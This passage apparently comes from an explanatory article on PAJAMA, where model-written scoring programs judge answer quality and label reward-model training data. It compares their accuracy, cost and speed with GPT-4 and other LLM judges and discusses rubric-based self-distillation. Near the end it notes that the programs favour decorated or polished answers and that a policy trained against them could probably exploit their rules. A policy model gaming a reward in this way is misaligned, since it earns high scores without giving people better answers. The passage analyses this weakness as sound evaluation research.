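1. The researchers described ten aspects of quality, such as relevance, readability and logical coherence.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 received one description at a time, along with ten labelled pairs of answers, and wrote a function that scores an answer. It wrote 80 in all. One program for coherence, for example, compares the words used in successive parts of an answer to detect changes of topic.
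3. Each program scored both answers in a pair and voted for the higher, or abstained if the gap was too small. The researchers used up to 500 labelled pairs to set each program's threshold.
4. They discarded programs that were right less than half the time and kept the best of the rest, between 8 and 21 per dataset.
5. A statistical model estimated each program's reliability from how often it agreed with the others, and weighted its votes accordingly.

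If the programs make independent errors, the vote of a program that is right with probability a should get a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). Suppose one program that is 80% accurate votes for answer A, and two that are 60% accurate vote for answer B. The odds in favour of A are 4 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 1.8 to 1, which gives A a 64% probability of being correct. The weighted vote therefore chooses A, while a simple majority vote would choose B.

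The programs agreed with the reference labels on 78.1% of pairs, averaged over five datasets, and judged 439 pairs a second. GPT-4.1 reached 87.7%. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, reached 84.1% at 30 pairs a second on a single graphics processor. Gemma would label 20,000 pairs in about 11 minutes, compared with 46 seconds for the programs. Unless a developer has far more pairs than that, the extra speed may not be worth the loss of accuracy.

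### The 20,000-pair experiment

Huang and colleagues also used the programs to label data for a reward model. They took 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, that already had labels from GPT-4. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on either the GPT-4 labels or the programs' labels:

| Dataset and labels | API cost | RewardBench | Test pairs from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
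| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 52.2% | 97.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 55.8% | 92.2% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 57.5% | 90.2% |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 61.6% | 82.8% |

The programs' labels cost about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4's and produced reward models that scored 3.60 and 4.05 points higher on RewardBench. The reward models trained on GPT-4's labels did better on test pairs from the same dataset, but GPT-4 had labelled those pairs too.

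The RewardBench gains are not strong evidence for programs, because all four reward models were poor. Guessing scores 50% on RewardBench, and the small R3 judge trained from Qwen3-4B scored 87.5%. The JudgeLM reward models did no better than guessing on code, whichever set of labels they were trained on. But the one trained on program labels chose the correct solution in 97.5% of mathematics pairs, so it was probably responding to some difference in style.

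An earlier version of PAJAMA produced nearly the opposite result. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) trained a smaller model on about 60,000 Prometheus pairs. It scored 91.9% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions and 82.3% on reasoning when trained with GPT-4's labels, but only 75.0% and 59.5% with labels from programs that GPT-4o had written. In the 2026 experiment, reward models trained on GPT-4's labels scored only 68.4% and 55.7% in those categories, which suggests that they were a weak baseline.

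GPT-4 is also an old and expensive judge to compare the programs against. At the September 2026 price of $0.39 per 1,000 short judgments, GPT-4.1 mini would label 20,000 pairs for about $8, roughly what the programs cost. The programs would still be much cheaper for millions of pairs, because their cost doesn't grow with the amount of data.

### What programs cannot judge

A program of this kind measures text features that are often poor substitutes for quality. The description of factual accuracy given to the program writer lists citations, names, dates and cautious wording as features to look for. An answer can have all of these and still recommend a dangerous dose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that programs may fail on complex reasoning and suggest sending uncertain cases to an LLM judge, which would bring back some of the judge calls.

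The weakness is clearest when the worse answer looks better. In some RewardBench pairs, the worse answer is polished but responds to a slightly different question from the one asked. On one set of such pairs, the reward model trained on the programs' Prometheus labels chose correctly 14.9% of the time, compared with 39.6% for the one trained on GPT-4's labels.

Programs give the developer more control than an outside judge. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect them, and anyone can read and edit their rules. After the researchers had Claude Code, a coding agent, revise the programs to ignore decoration such as headings and emojis, adding decoration changed 13.7% of verdicts, down from 23.1%. But the decorated answer now won 53.3% of the time, up from 48.9%, so the edit made the programs more consistent but didn't remove the bias.

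Huang and colleagues did not train a policy against the programs. Rules that reward features such as names, dates and linking words would probably be easy for a policy to exploit.

### What a strong model still supplies

Self-distillation still needs rubrics. Li and colleagues used several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to write the rubrics in RubricHub. The policies trained on these rubrics needed no judge, but they learned the frontier models' criteria for a good answer.

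A developer may be able to use a weaker rubric writer. When Gu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write the rubrics for its own training, it reached an average score of 69.9, compared with 70.6 when a specially trained rubric writer wrote them. This fits their finding that the wrong rubric worked almost as well as the right one. Rubrics used for grading seem to need more care. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that ordinary models wrote weak rubrics unless they had relevant material to work from, and fell short of human writers even then.

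PAJAMA depends on a strong model to write the programs. On JudgeLM, programs by Claude Opus 4.6 were right 81.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those by GPT-4o. The system also needs labelled pairs, which came from GPT-4 for JudgeLM and Prometheus. With the programs already chosen, fitting the voting weights on 25 pairs instead of 500 hardly changed accuracy, so a developer might be able to label enough pairs by hand.

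With both methods, the developer also needs a way to check the finished policy or reward model. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade 300 RubricHub answers after every 50 training steps, or roughly 3,000 answers in a medical run. They also used those grades to choose which version of the policy to keep.
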